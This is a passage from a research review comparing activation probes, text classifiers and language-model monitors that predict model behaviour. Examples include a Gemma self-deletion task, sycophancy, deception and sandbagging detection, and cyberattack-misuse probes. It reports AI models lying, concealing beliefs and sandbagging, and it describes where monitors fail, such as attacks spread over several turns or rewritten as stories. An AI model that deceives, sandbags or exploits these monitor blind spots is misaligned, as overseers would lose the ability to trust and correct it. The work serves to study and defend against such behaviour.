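In all these studies, much of what a probe learns about correctness is also available from the question or from another model, and the exact source of the states makes little difference on average. Karvonen and colleagues' results on edited prompts are consistent with this. The evidence for privileged information comes mainly from unusual cases, such as a fact that one model has learned and another hasn't, or a decision that a paraphrase can reverse.

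We don't yet know how well a strong outside reader could predict behaviour that depends on a model's own inclinations. An experiment on the hint task could train the same kind of monitor on the original run, on a reformatted copy processed by the same model, and on the same transcript processed by a more capable model. If predictions from the reformatted copy were much better than those from the more capable model, the original model's states would contain information that the more capable model couldn't recover. If they were equally good, the monitor's success on the copy would not require privileged information.

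When testing predictions of correctness, researchers could choose the difficult questions without using the outside model's answers, by taking questions that about half of a separate group of models answered correctly. This would reduce the influence of shared difficulty without causing the outside model's private information to worsen its predictions.

The tests should also include new data. Ashuach and colleagues trained and tested within each collection, and Oldfield and colleagues drew training and test examples from the same source. On ParaRel, the probe's lead over a question classifier was larger on new domains than on familiar ones. A target model's own hidden states might likewise have a larger advantage over another model's states when the topic changes, even if the two perform almost equally well on familiar questions.

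## Text classifiers, probes and language-model monitors compared on the same tasks

Most comparisons between hidden states and text involve one behaviour and one or two competing predictors. Ivanova and colleagues built a testbed of nine tasks to compare several kinds of probe, a text classifier and language-model monitors on the same examples. They looked for tasks where reading the chain of thought isn't enough, so that new methods would have room to improve.

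### Nine tasks and eight methods

The model under study is Gemma 3 27B in the self-deletion task and Qwen3-32B in the others.

| Task | What the method predicts | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of reasoning | Whether the reasoning will end within 100 tokens | Training on mathematics and logic puzzles | Training on a mixture of other topics |
| Self-deletion | Whether Gemma's next reply will contain a shutdown command | Training on mathematics and logic puzzles | Training on a mixture of other topics |
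| Follow-up question | Whether the reasoning raises or lowers the confidence the model later states | Testing on ethical dilemmas | Testing on mathematics and logic puzzles |
| User's opinion | Whether the user's opinion changed the model's verdict | Testing on moral anecdotes | Testing on sarcasm in online comments |
| Professor's hint | Whether the hint changed the answer | Testing mainly on moral dilemmas | Testing on physical common sense |
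| Atypical answer | Whether the model seldom gives this answer to this question | Testing mainly on moral dilemmas | Testing on physical common sense |
| Atypical length | Whether the reasoning is longer or shorter than usual for this prompt | Testing on mathematics puzzles | Testing on graduate-level chemistry |
| Answer entropy | How undecided the model is partway through its reasoning | Testing mainly on science questions | Testing on medicine, logic, reading comprehension and blackmail scenarios |
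| Compression | Which sentences to keep in a shortened chain of thought | Seven collections together | No separate test |

As the table shows, "out of distribution" refers to new training data for the first two tasks and to new test data for the others, so a harder test can't explain a lower score on the first two. Ivanova and colleagues made the unusual choice to change the training data because test examples take many runs to label, and they plan to repeat those experiments with new test data, as is usual.

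Four of the eight methods learn from each task's labelled examples: a TF-IDF classifier, a linear probe, an attention probe and an SAE probe. The other four are GPT-5.2 monitors, which differ in whether they are given a few solved examples and whether they reply with a score or a yes or no.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a hidden state h as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from the list. In its basic form,

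f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings the rebuilt state ĥ close to h while penalising large values in f, so that only a few features are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as arithmetic or words of doubt.

The SAE probe uses an existing SAE and takes each feature's highest value across the tokens, so a feature with values of 0, 3 and 1 on three tokens counts as 3. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the features that correlate best with it.

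For each type of probe, Ivanova and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest g-mean² on validation data. None of the eight methods uses the model's attention patterns.

Besides controlling for length, they balanced the test examples in the first two tasks so that recognising the prompt wouldn't help. For each prompt, the numbers of positive and negative examples differ by at most one. This removes the advantage that recognising hard problems gave in Campos and colleagues' pooled scores.

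### The end of reasoning

Qwen often keeps checking an answer it has already found. On a competition problem about ice-cream flavours, it rechecked its answer 13 times without changing it. Someone who expected the reasoning to end after each confirmation would have been wrong repeatedly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the passages in which Qwen states a final answer, and every test prefix ends just before one of them, so even the negatives look as if the model is about to finish. When a run had several positives, Ivanova and colleagues kept the one furthest from the end of the reasoning, to make the positives less obvious too.

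After training on the non-mathematical mixture, all three types of probe had an AUROC above 0.90. Even with only 58 test prefixes, the standard error at that level is about 0.04. The monitors that gave scores reached just 0.60 to 0.62 in distribution, and out of distribution the monitors did worse than guessing. The table shows how often each monitor predicted that the reasoning would soon end, which was true of half the prefixes:

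| Monitor | Yes, in distribution | Yes, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Score, no examples | 76% | 93% |
| Score, a few examples | 67% | 93% |
| Yes or no, no examples | 97% | 97% |
| Yes or no, a few examples | 100% | 100% |

On a balanced test set, if a monitor predicts yes for a share s of cases, and s is at least one half, its g-mean² can be at most 2(1 − s). At 93 percent the limit is 0.14, even if every "no" is right. A better threshold would remove this limit, but the monitors also ranked the prefixes poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

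The TF-IDF classifier and the probes both beat every monitor. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that monitors reading the chain of thought miss the signal, but the classifier's result shows that the text must contain some of it. The classifier and the probes were trained on the large training set, while the monitors had a few examples at most and little chance to learn how Qwen tends to behave. A language model fine-tuned on the same prefixes would be a fairer test of whether the hidden states contain more than the text.

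*The termination circuit* gives some reason to expect that they do. It traces the decision to stop reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, to a few feed-forward blocks near the end of the network. But that analysis covers the moment when the model writes the end marker, and the probes had to predict the marker at least 20 tokens earlier.

### Gemma's shutdown command

In the self-deletion task, the prompt tells Gemma that it can type a command to delete itself if it gets frustrated. The user then rejects every answer. In one conversation, about the number of holes in a sliced bagel, Gemma's replies became more and more self-critical until the 16th ended with the command.

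Ivanova and colleagues sampled 30 continuations of each test conversation. They labeled a conversation positive if Gemma typed the command in its next reply in at least 80 percent of continuations, and negative if it did so within its next two replies in at most 20 percent. Because self-deletion usually comes late in a conversation, they paired each positive with a negative that had the same number of replies and a last reply of similar length.

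Linear and SAE probes had the highest g-mean², well ahead of every text-based method. TF-IDF, attention probes and monitors were moderately above chance. But the monitors that gave scores had a similar AUROC to the probes, so they ranked the conversations about as well. Their g-mean² was lower because their thresholds were poor, which makes the gap weak evidence that hidden states contain more information about self-deletion than the conversation does.

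The validation sets used to choose the thresholds contained only 32 puzzle conversations and 52 chemistry conversations. The smaller set has about 16 positives, so one conversation changes the true-positive rate by 6 percentage points. The threshold that works best on sets this small can easily work poorly on the test set.

Some predictors, including linear and SAE probes, did better when trained on the more varied mixture than on the puzzle data. The mixture came from 772 prompts, compared with 31 for the puzzle data. It also had about 50 percent more training examples, which may have helped.

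Ivanova and colleagues also attribute a rise in the AUROC of the monitor without examples to the mixture's variety, but this can't be the cause, because that monitor learns nothing from the training data and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The test conversations were the same, so the rise probably reflects random variation in GPT-5.2's scores. Small differences between methods on this task may also be random.

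### Answers to a follow-up question

In this task, Qwen reasons about a question and answers it, and the user then asks it to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. In one dilemma, a student who has played video games all night must decide whether to confess to a teacher. Two chains of thought both led to a confession, but Qwen's stated confidence averaged 9.67 after the one that weighed the options in the first person and 6.87 after the one that discussed "the student" in the third person.

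To get labels, Ivanova and colleagues ran each prompt 100 times and chose the five chains of thought with the most unusual confidence scores. They inserted each one into 15 new conversations and kept it only if the resulting scores still differed significantly from the usual scores. The method has to predict whether the chain of thought raises or lowers the stated confidence.

No method had a g-mean² above 0.48 on new ethical dilemmas, and all did poorly when the test moved to puzzles. The probes and TF-IDF had scored highest on the dilemmas but fell to almost zero on the puzzles, probably because they gave almost every case the same label. The monitors had scored lower on the dilemmas, but their scores fell less.

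The attention probe still had an AUROC of 0.6 on the puzzles, which Ivanova and colleagues take as a sign that it kept some information but had a badly placed threshold. With 88 test cases, the standard error is about 0.06, so its ranking may have been close to chance, and a new threshold would probably not make it useful.

The task's design makes success unlikely. When Qwen rates its confidence, it has access only to its answer, not its earlier reasoning. The predictor receives the reasoning but not the answer, so it has to predict the answer and then how that answer would affect the rating. The trained methods also had only 286 training examples, all from ethical dilemmas, and confidence may look different in mathematics.

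### Agreement with a user's opinion

The sycophancy task uses moral anecdotes from Reddit on which most human voters agreed. Its design follows OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Qwen judges whether the author was in the wrong, in 50 runs with a user's opinion in the prompt and 50 without.

Ivanova and colleagues label runs according to how much the opinion changes the share of runs that agree with it. If the share rises by more than 30 percentage points, and fewer than 15 percent of runs agreed without the opinion, they label the agreeing runs sycophantic. If it rises by less than 5 points, they label the runs that give the model's usual verdict not sycophantic. A given pair of anecdote and opinion can therefore supply only one of the two labels, so a predictor can do well by recognising the anecdotes on which an opinion is likely to change the model's verdict.

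On new anecdotes, linear probes scored a g-mean² of 0.809, and the yes-or-no monitor with a few examples scored 0.825. In a new domain, where Qwen judged whether Reddit comments were sarcastic after a user gave an opinion, the probes and monitors fell to about chance, and TF-IDF's score fell the least. Sycophancy apparently leaves some traces in the wording, which fits the small gap between TF-IDF and probes in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*.

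AUROC fell less than g-mean² on sarcasm, so a large part of the drop came from thresholds chosen on the anecdotes. This doesn't explain the drop for monitors that reply yes or no, because they have no numerical threshold. Those monitors may have used a standard for sycophancy that suited moral verdicts but not sarcasm.

A much simpler predictor, the entropy of Qwen's answer after each sentence of its reasoning, did about as well as the best methods. The sycophantic runs had higher average entropy throughout their reasoning, and entropy alone gave an AUROC of 0.83. The post calls this an out-of-distribution figure but reports it with the description of the anecdotes, so it is unclear which data produced it.

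Entropy's success suggests that the label partly measures uncertainty, because choosing anecdotes on which the opinion has a large effect also tends to select close decisions. Oldfield and colleagues later had success with the logit margin on anecdotes from the same source, which is consistent with this explanation.

Uncertainty can help a developer find answers that a user may have changed, but it is a shortcut when the goal is to detect reasoning aimed at pleasing the user. A probe with an AUROC of 0.83 may have learned only this shortcut. Matching the sycophantic and other runs by entropy, as the testbed does with length in other tasks, would show whether a probe or monitor detects anything besides uncertainty.

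### Hints, unusual answers and compressed reasoning

The methods ranked differently when the opinion was a Stanford professor's instead of the user's. The monitors scored highest in distribution, with a g-mean² of 0.77, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for the probes and TF-IDF. On questions about physical common sense, the monitor without examples fell to 0.46 and TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40, while the attention probe rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

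TF-IDF transferred better than the other methods from moral anecdotes to sarcasm, but here it was among the worst. The attention probe's lead is uncertain because the new test has only 20 questions. The methods had a higher g-mean² but a lower AUROC on this task than on the user's opinion, so their thresholds worked better but they ranked examples less accurately.

In the atypical-answer task, a method receives one chain of thought and classifies it as leading to the model's common or rare answer. For example, Qwen recommends reporting a younger sibling for shoplifting in 77 percent of runs, so reporting is its common answer. For each question, Ivanova and colleagues took 15 runs with the common answer and 15 with the rare one, and matched them by length. Most methods were barely above chance on new data.

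TF-IDF scored 0.246 and then 0.241, which is at chance both times. It was described as the most stable method because it kept 98 percent of its score. TF-IDF failed at ranking, and entropy didn't help either. A single run may not show how often the model gives the same answer.

The monitors did better than most trained methods at recognising unusually long or short reasoning. Methods couldn't rely on absolute length, because the long and short examples differed by only about 2.5 percent in average word count. A language model can estimate how much reasoning a prompt normally requires and compare the text with that estimate. The attention probe did about as well as the monitors, perhaps by measuring how much self-checking the reasoning contains.

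In the answer-entropy task, each method predicts a number and is scored by R² = 1 − MSE/variance, where MSE is the average squared error. Always predicting the average scores 0. In distribution, the attention probe had an R² of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for the best monitor and 0.15 for TF-IDF. On four new collections, the median R² was negative for every method, including −0.88 for the attention probe and −1.64 for the monitor without examples.

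The predictors may still be able to rank points by entropy despite these negative scores. Suppose the true entropies at two points are 0.01 and 0.05, and a predictor gives 0.21 and 0.25. The order is right and each error is only 0.20, but the variance is so small that R² is 1 − 0.04/0.0004 = −99. The average entropy on the reading-comprehension collection was 0.03, so errors of scale could have had a similar effect there. Ivanova and colleagues find this explanation plausible, and a rank correlation would test it.

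Only the compression task uses attention patterns. In this task, a method must keep a few early sentences and delete the others while changing the model's next words and its answer as little as possible. Choosing sentences by attention weight best preserved the next words but was less effective for the answer. Trying every sentence in turn and keeping the best one preserved the answer very well. That sentence was often at the beginning of the reasoning, where the attention methods seldom selected sentences.

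### What the averages conceal

On the seven yes-or-no tasks, each of the four trained methods had a higher average g-mean² out of distribution than any of the monitors. TF-IDF and attention probes had the highest medians. Across all nine tasks, the best non-monitor method beat the best monitor on six. If both sides were equally likely to win each task, the non-monitor side would win six or more about a quarter of the time.

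Ivanova and colleagues also put monitors at a disadvantage by preferring tasks on which monitors did badly. For example, they replaced an early version of the professor's hint because monitors did too well on it. They acknowledge that most of the tasks are unlike real uses of monitoring, largely because monitors already do well in real uses. The averages therefore can't show which method would work best on a typical monitoring task.

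All the monitors used GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort with a few versions of the prompt, and another model or prompt might have done better. The trained methods had labelled examples of the behaviour they were predicting. Ivanova and colleagues point this out and don't claim that probes or TF-IDF are better monitors in general.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) compares methods for forecasting lies by AI agents. It includes a trained text classifier, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of access to hidden states. An ensemble of hidden-state predictors scored 0.851, the trained text classifier 0.816, a single hidden-state predictor 0.795, and an untrained monitor of the chain of thought 0.675. Training on text therefore made a larger difference than replacing the text classifier with the ensemble, though the 959 test episodes contained only 65 lies.

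The untrained monitor is still the relevant comparison for a developer without labelled examples. The ensemble's lead over it was larger when the prompt encouraged the agent to obscure its reasoning, with the ensemble scoring 0.885 and the monitor 0.653.

### Better monitors and human readers

The testbed's first conference version, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, had five tasks. It found that methods trained on a task's own data could perform strongly, while off-the-shelf methods and standard monitors generalised poorly. The later nine-task version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, tests this contrast against stronger competitors, adding monitors with optimised prompts, human reviewers, and a language-model agent that can use interpretability tools.

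Both the monitors with optimised prompts and the human reviewers often did no better than chance. Poor prompts therefore don't explain all of the original monitors' failures, although a monitor trained on thousands of examples might still do better.

The conference paper concludes that no method dominates, because trained classifiers, the agent and monitors each do best on some tasks. The earlier forum post emphasised that trained methods tend to do best both in and out of distribution, although one of its captions notes that no single method dominates. The later conclusion is more cautious because it is based on results for each task and on comparison with stronger competitors. A small lead in an average over seven tasks does not reliably predict which method will work best on a new task.

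The paper also combines all the methods into an ensemble, using in-distribution results for selection and new data only for scoring. A developer could therefore follow the same procedure without labelled examples from the new setting. The ensemble beat the human baseline on six of the seven main tasks, but the human reviewers often performed at chance, so beating them doesn't show that the ensemble is accurate enough to rely on.

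## Why probes for deception and misuse lose accuracy on new data

Ivanova and colleagues could collect tens of thousands of examples of a model about to stop reasoning, because every run ends. Examples of deception and misuse are much harder to find. Researchers have few confirmed cases of a capable model lying to protect a hidden goal, and a company preparing for a new kind of attack may have no examples. Both therefore train probes on staged data, in which a model lies because someone told it to or another model writes the examples. The data these probes are later used on nearly always differs from this training data.

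### Instructed honesty and role-play

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a linear probe on pairs of examples with opposite instructions. One instruction was "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other had "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers inserted the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply to both. The probe learned to tell from the reply's hidden states which instruction came before it.

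Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and explain why it ignores the last five tokens of each reply. The remaining tokens, such as "The blue whale is the", don't yet show whether the statement is true, so the probe can't simply learn to recognise false statements. But the researchers wrote the replies, so the model didn't choose to lie, and the probe may learn only that the model was instructed to deceive.

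Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built a role-play dataset. A model responds to scenarios that give it a reason to lie, and GPT-4o labels each response as honest or deceptive. The model writes the lies itself, although it is still playing a role.

The instructed-honesty probe transferred well to more realistic deception, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on an evaluation). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, after which the probe caught 73.2 percent. The correction does not change the AUROC results.

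The probe also raised false alarms on honest answers and fiction. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was told to protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may react to a departure from the expected role rather than to a false statement.

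*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports mixed results for probes trained with very similar instructions. Auditors had to find out which models were sandbagging. One sandbagging model, Cedar, had high deception scores across many evaluations, and no other model showed the same pattern. But in tic-tac-toe, Cedar's scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. Another sandbagging model, Oak, scored no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had received its password. A probe may therefore help identify a suspicious model without identifying its individual deceptive acts.

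Cooney and colleagues tested a larger change, from models that lie because of a prompt to models that lie because of their training. They trained 13 reasoning models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but tells the user it has no information about their gender.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, where guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85: the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a classifier on output probabilities, and a new probe trained on answers to follow-up questions about lying. On the trained models, the two older methods fell to about chance (0.50 and 0.52) and the new probe fell to 0.65. A language-model monitor that could read the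 chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had verified the hidden beliefs by finding them in the chain of thought.

Verification matters because a model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it, or may repeat it without believing anything. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing models trained this way and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Some deception probes may therefore have appeared to fail in earlier tests because the labels were wrong. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the low scores on the 13 verified models.

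Deception may be several different behaviours, so a probe trained to detect one may miss the others. Alternatively, the hidden states may contain the right information, but the probe may learn a direction that works only on its training data. Longer prompts and multi-turn conversations can also change the probe's scores, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

### Several kinds of deception

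Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. A lie told in role-play raises the first by 1, and sandbagging raises the second by 1. A probe trained on role-play learns the weights (1, 0), so it gives sandbagged answers the same score as honest ones, and its AUROC on sandbagging is 0.5. Weights of (1, 1) would detect both kinds of deception, but the probe would need examples of both to learn them.

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether probes for particular kinds of deception outperform a general one. They took 16 kinds from a 1991 classification, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, and had a language model write an honest and a deceptive instruction for each. They trained one probe on Gemma 2 9B per pair of instructions, using the same statements each time, and tested the probes on ten collections of the model's own responses. The table shows AUROC for the probe trained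 with the original instructions and for the specialised probe that did best on each collection.

| Test collection | Original instructions | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| A game that requires convincing lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |
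| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

A single probe, chosen for its performance on a small validation set, averaged only 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it.

The average of 0.797 overstates what a developer could achieve, because the best probe for each collection was chosen by its score on that same collection. When each collection was split in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent if the ranking were random. The specialised probes therefore do differ consistently, but a developer without labelled examples wouldn't know which to choose.

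To test whether a probe can be chosen by the name of the deception alone, they generated a new collection for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe was among the best three for 8 of them. Random rankings would give about 3, so the names are informative, but choosing by name still missed the best three half the time. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of the 16 collections. On several collections, including evasion and forgery, many of the probes did well, which suggests that some kinds of deception look much alike in the hidden states. The scores of six probes, including those for exaggeration, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with each other.

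The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC across 2,000 probes, while the choice of training statements accounted for 2.5 percent. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were similar. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the statement is about. But these percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. All the training statements were simple facts inserted by the researchers, and the choice of statements might have mattered much more if some had been lies written by the model itself.

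Differences between kinds of deception can't explain the whole loss. Probes trained on the test collections themselves had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so choosing the best specialised probe recovered less than half of the possible gain. Some of the remaining gap may come from shortcuts within each collection, which would raise the scores of probes trained on that collection.

### Useful information, wrong direction

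A probe can also fail even when the new kind of deception is visible in the hidden states. In another example with two numbers, the first measures theatrical language and the second conflict with what the model believes. In role-play data, lies average (2, 1) and honest replies average (0, 0), so a simple probe learns the weights (2, 1). On new data, an honest but theatrical reply of (1, 0) scores 2, and a plainly worded lie of (0, 1) scores 1. The probe wrongly rates the honest reply as more deceptive, although the second number alone would rank the two correctly.

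Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the role-play data of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They averaged the hidden states over each response and found the principal components of the role-play data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Keeping the top 100 reduces each response to 100 numbers:

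z = Vᵀh

score = w·z + b

Here h is the averaged state after standardisation, and the columns of V are the 100 directions. Yoo and Skapars kept V fixed and trained w and b either on role-play or on the new data. If the probe trained on the new data does well, the 100 numbers contain enough information, and the role-play probe's errors must come from its w and b.

The table shows AUROC on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset. The scores for probes trained on the new data come from cross-validation.

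| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirmation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on new data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The missing accuracy could therefore be reached using directions taken from the role-play data. This doesn't show that the role-play probe could have learned to reach it. A probe trained on sandbagging would find a better direction for detecting sandbagging even if role-play lies and sandbagging were different behaviours. It might also have found a shortcut, such as a difference in format between honest and sandbagged answers.

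Yoo and Skapars then looked for a small set of components that would let a probe trained on role-play transfer to new data. Starting from none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the score on the new data, while still training the weights only on role-play. With 14 or 15 components on average, this raised the AUROC to 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the new data. Choosing the components that varied most, or those the original role-play probe weighted most heavily, was much less effective on these two collections.

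The search used labels from the new data to choose among 100 components, so the improvement may not show that a probe trained on role-play captures the right distinction once the misleading components are removed. Even if the two behaviours had nothing in common, about half of the components would have weights of the same sign for both by chance, and the search could select those. Repeating the search with a probe trained on something unrelated, such as spam, would show how much of the improvement comes from using the new labels to choose components.

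Another experiment avoids the problem by using no labels from the new data. For each component, a language model read the role-play responses at the two extremes, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest rating given, in two separate runs. A role-play probe restricted to these components scored 0.881 on insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, compared with 0.706 and 0.606 for a probe using the full state.

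The improvement on reports is good evidence that role-play data contain a transferable signal that ordinary training obscures. The small gain on sandbagging could reflect either a poor choice of components or a real difference between the behaviours. Both results come from one model and one source of training data.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) provides a cleaner test by changing the writing style. Probes for Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the original data, but their performance fell sharply on text in other styles. Probes trained on several styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they hadn't encountered. Evidently, the information needed to detect deception was still present when the style changed, but narrow training data had led the original probes to rely on the wrong features.

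The same work tested whether the probes were detecting uncertainty instead of deception, which was a serious possibility for the sycophancy task in Ivanova and colleagues' testbed. Removing the part of the signal that entropy could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. The work also found that a single direction captured the deception only partly, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, and that probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. So narrow training data and several kinds of deception can both contribute to the same failure.

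### Long prompts and conversations

Kramár and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that format matters. Their cyberattack probes worked on short prompts but missed nearly all attacks in very long ones. The researchers made the long prompts by adding code before, after or around a short request, so the kind of misuse was the same.

Taking the highest token score instead of an average prevents the code from diluting the request's score, but it makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.01 percent chance of raising an alarm, and one with a million tokens has a 63 percent chance.

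Kramár and colleagues' compromise is to compute an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average:

score = max_t [ Σ_j a_j (v·y_j) / Σ_j a_j ]

Both sums run over the ten tokens ending at token t. The vector y_j is token j's hidden state after a small neural network has processed it, v is a learned vector, and a_j is the token's attention weight. The formula shows one set of attention weights, but the probe uses ten. A request of a few dozen tokens can fill a window, so the surrounding code no longer dilutes it. A single misleading token also has less influence than it would if the probe simply took the maximum over tokens.

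The table compares this design with other probes and with three language models that read the text. Each figure is a percentage of the prompts of that type. All the probes were trained on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, and one was also trained on long prompts.

| Predictor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
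|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Attention probe, scored by the maximum | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
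| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 14.8 |

The ten-token windows nearly solved the problem of length without compute-intensive training on long prompts. A different way of combining the token scores was enough to find most of the attacks, so the concept of a cyberattack and the hidden states at the request cannot have changed much.

Attacks spread over several turns remained difficult to detect. In these conversations, the user begins with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious later. The ten-token windows still missed 26 percent of them, even though the probes had trained on such conversations, so unfamiliar format alone can't explain the misses. One possible reason is that the user's intention is spread over several messages, so no short stretch of text shows it fully. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer attacks but flagged more harmless conversations, so part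 of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. The percentages for harmless conversations are consistent with a set of just 61, which would make them imprecise.

The designs also differed in how well they caught disguised attacks. When Kramár and colleagues applied published jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, the averaged linear probe missed 70 percent of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7 percent and the ten-token windows missed 2.4 percent. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the windows missed 42 percent and Flash missed 21 percent, so a design that handles length well can still fail on new wording.

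Across all tests, the ten-token windows had a weighted error of 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21 for Pro and 3.71 for Flash Lite. The weighting counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare in real traffic. Another variant of the probe had an error of 2.50 percent in the paper's results table, which is worse than Flash and Pro, although the paper's text describes it as better than all the language models.

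The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two: they used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest of the prompts to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read about 8 percent of the prompts, the combination had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. The combination could also match or beat Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges for most of these comparisons overlap. This work informed the probes that Google now uses to detect misuse of Gemini.

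### More varied training data

Probes trained on synthetic data don't necessarily fail on real text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise situations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical emergencies. GPT-4o generated a wide range of situations, then wrote short texts about them in four languages and in several lengths, tones and formats. The paper also used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label.

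Probes trained on synthetic data to detect high-stakes conversations had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health, and attempts to provoke harmful answers. They performed about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, some of them fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. The best monitors were larger models that were prompted but not fine-tuned. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe detected 43 percent of high-stakes cases and the best monitor detected 55 percent.

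The difference in compute was much larger. For each token, the attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations, compared with 16 billion for a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters and 140 billion for one with 70 billion. The probe therefore needs about a millionth of the operations of the smaller monitor. These figures exclude the compute used to produce the hidden states, which is reasonable only if the model is already processing the conversation.

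As with Gemini, combining the probe with a monitor was more efficient than using a monitor for every case. The researchers sent the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median to a monitor and averaged the two scores. When the monitor was better than the probe, this usually matched the monitor's performance at a third to half of its cost.

High stakes are easier to recognise than deception because they are usually evident in the text. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data by reading the text, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe can transfer when the evidence is hidden from a reader. The probe still relied on individual words. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when the researchers deleted "emergency". Requests for "responsible money laundering" could also mislead it, as could a harmful request at the end of a question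 about holiday plans.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, applied the same strategy to deception, with larger probes and a much more varied collection of false statements. The probes transferred to new settings, including AI agents that were secretly working on a task the user hadn't requested, and adding training data kept improving the results. The probes' AUROC was close to or above that of text monitors, and the probes cost much less to run. The monitors could read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that the probes would beat a monitor that also reads the chain of thought.

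The probes also recognised most of the false denials by the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, so the earlier failure on these models doesn't mean that their hidden states lack the information. A general detector could still work even though deception takes many forms, but a larger probe may detect those forms by learning several separate signals.

Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in real use. They set the alarm thresholds for the agent tests using harmless steps from the same test data, so their results are stronger evidence that the probes rank cases well than that a fixed threshold would work in a new setting.

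### A few real examples

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied what a developer could do after confirming only a few cases of misbehaviour. They varied the number of positive examples and used either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available. The two tasks were detecting spam emails with Gemma 2 9B and detecting dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

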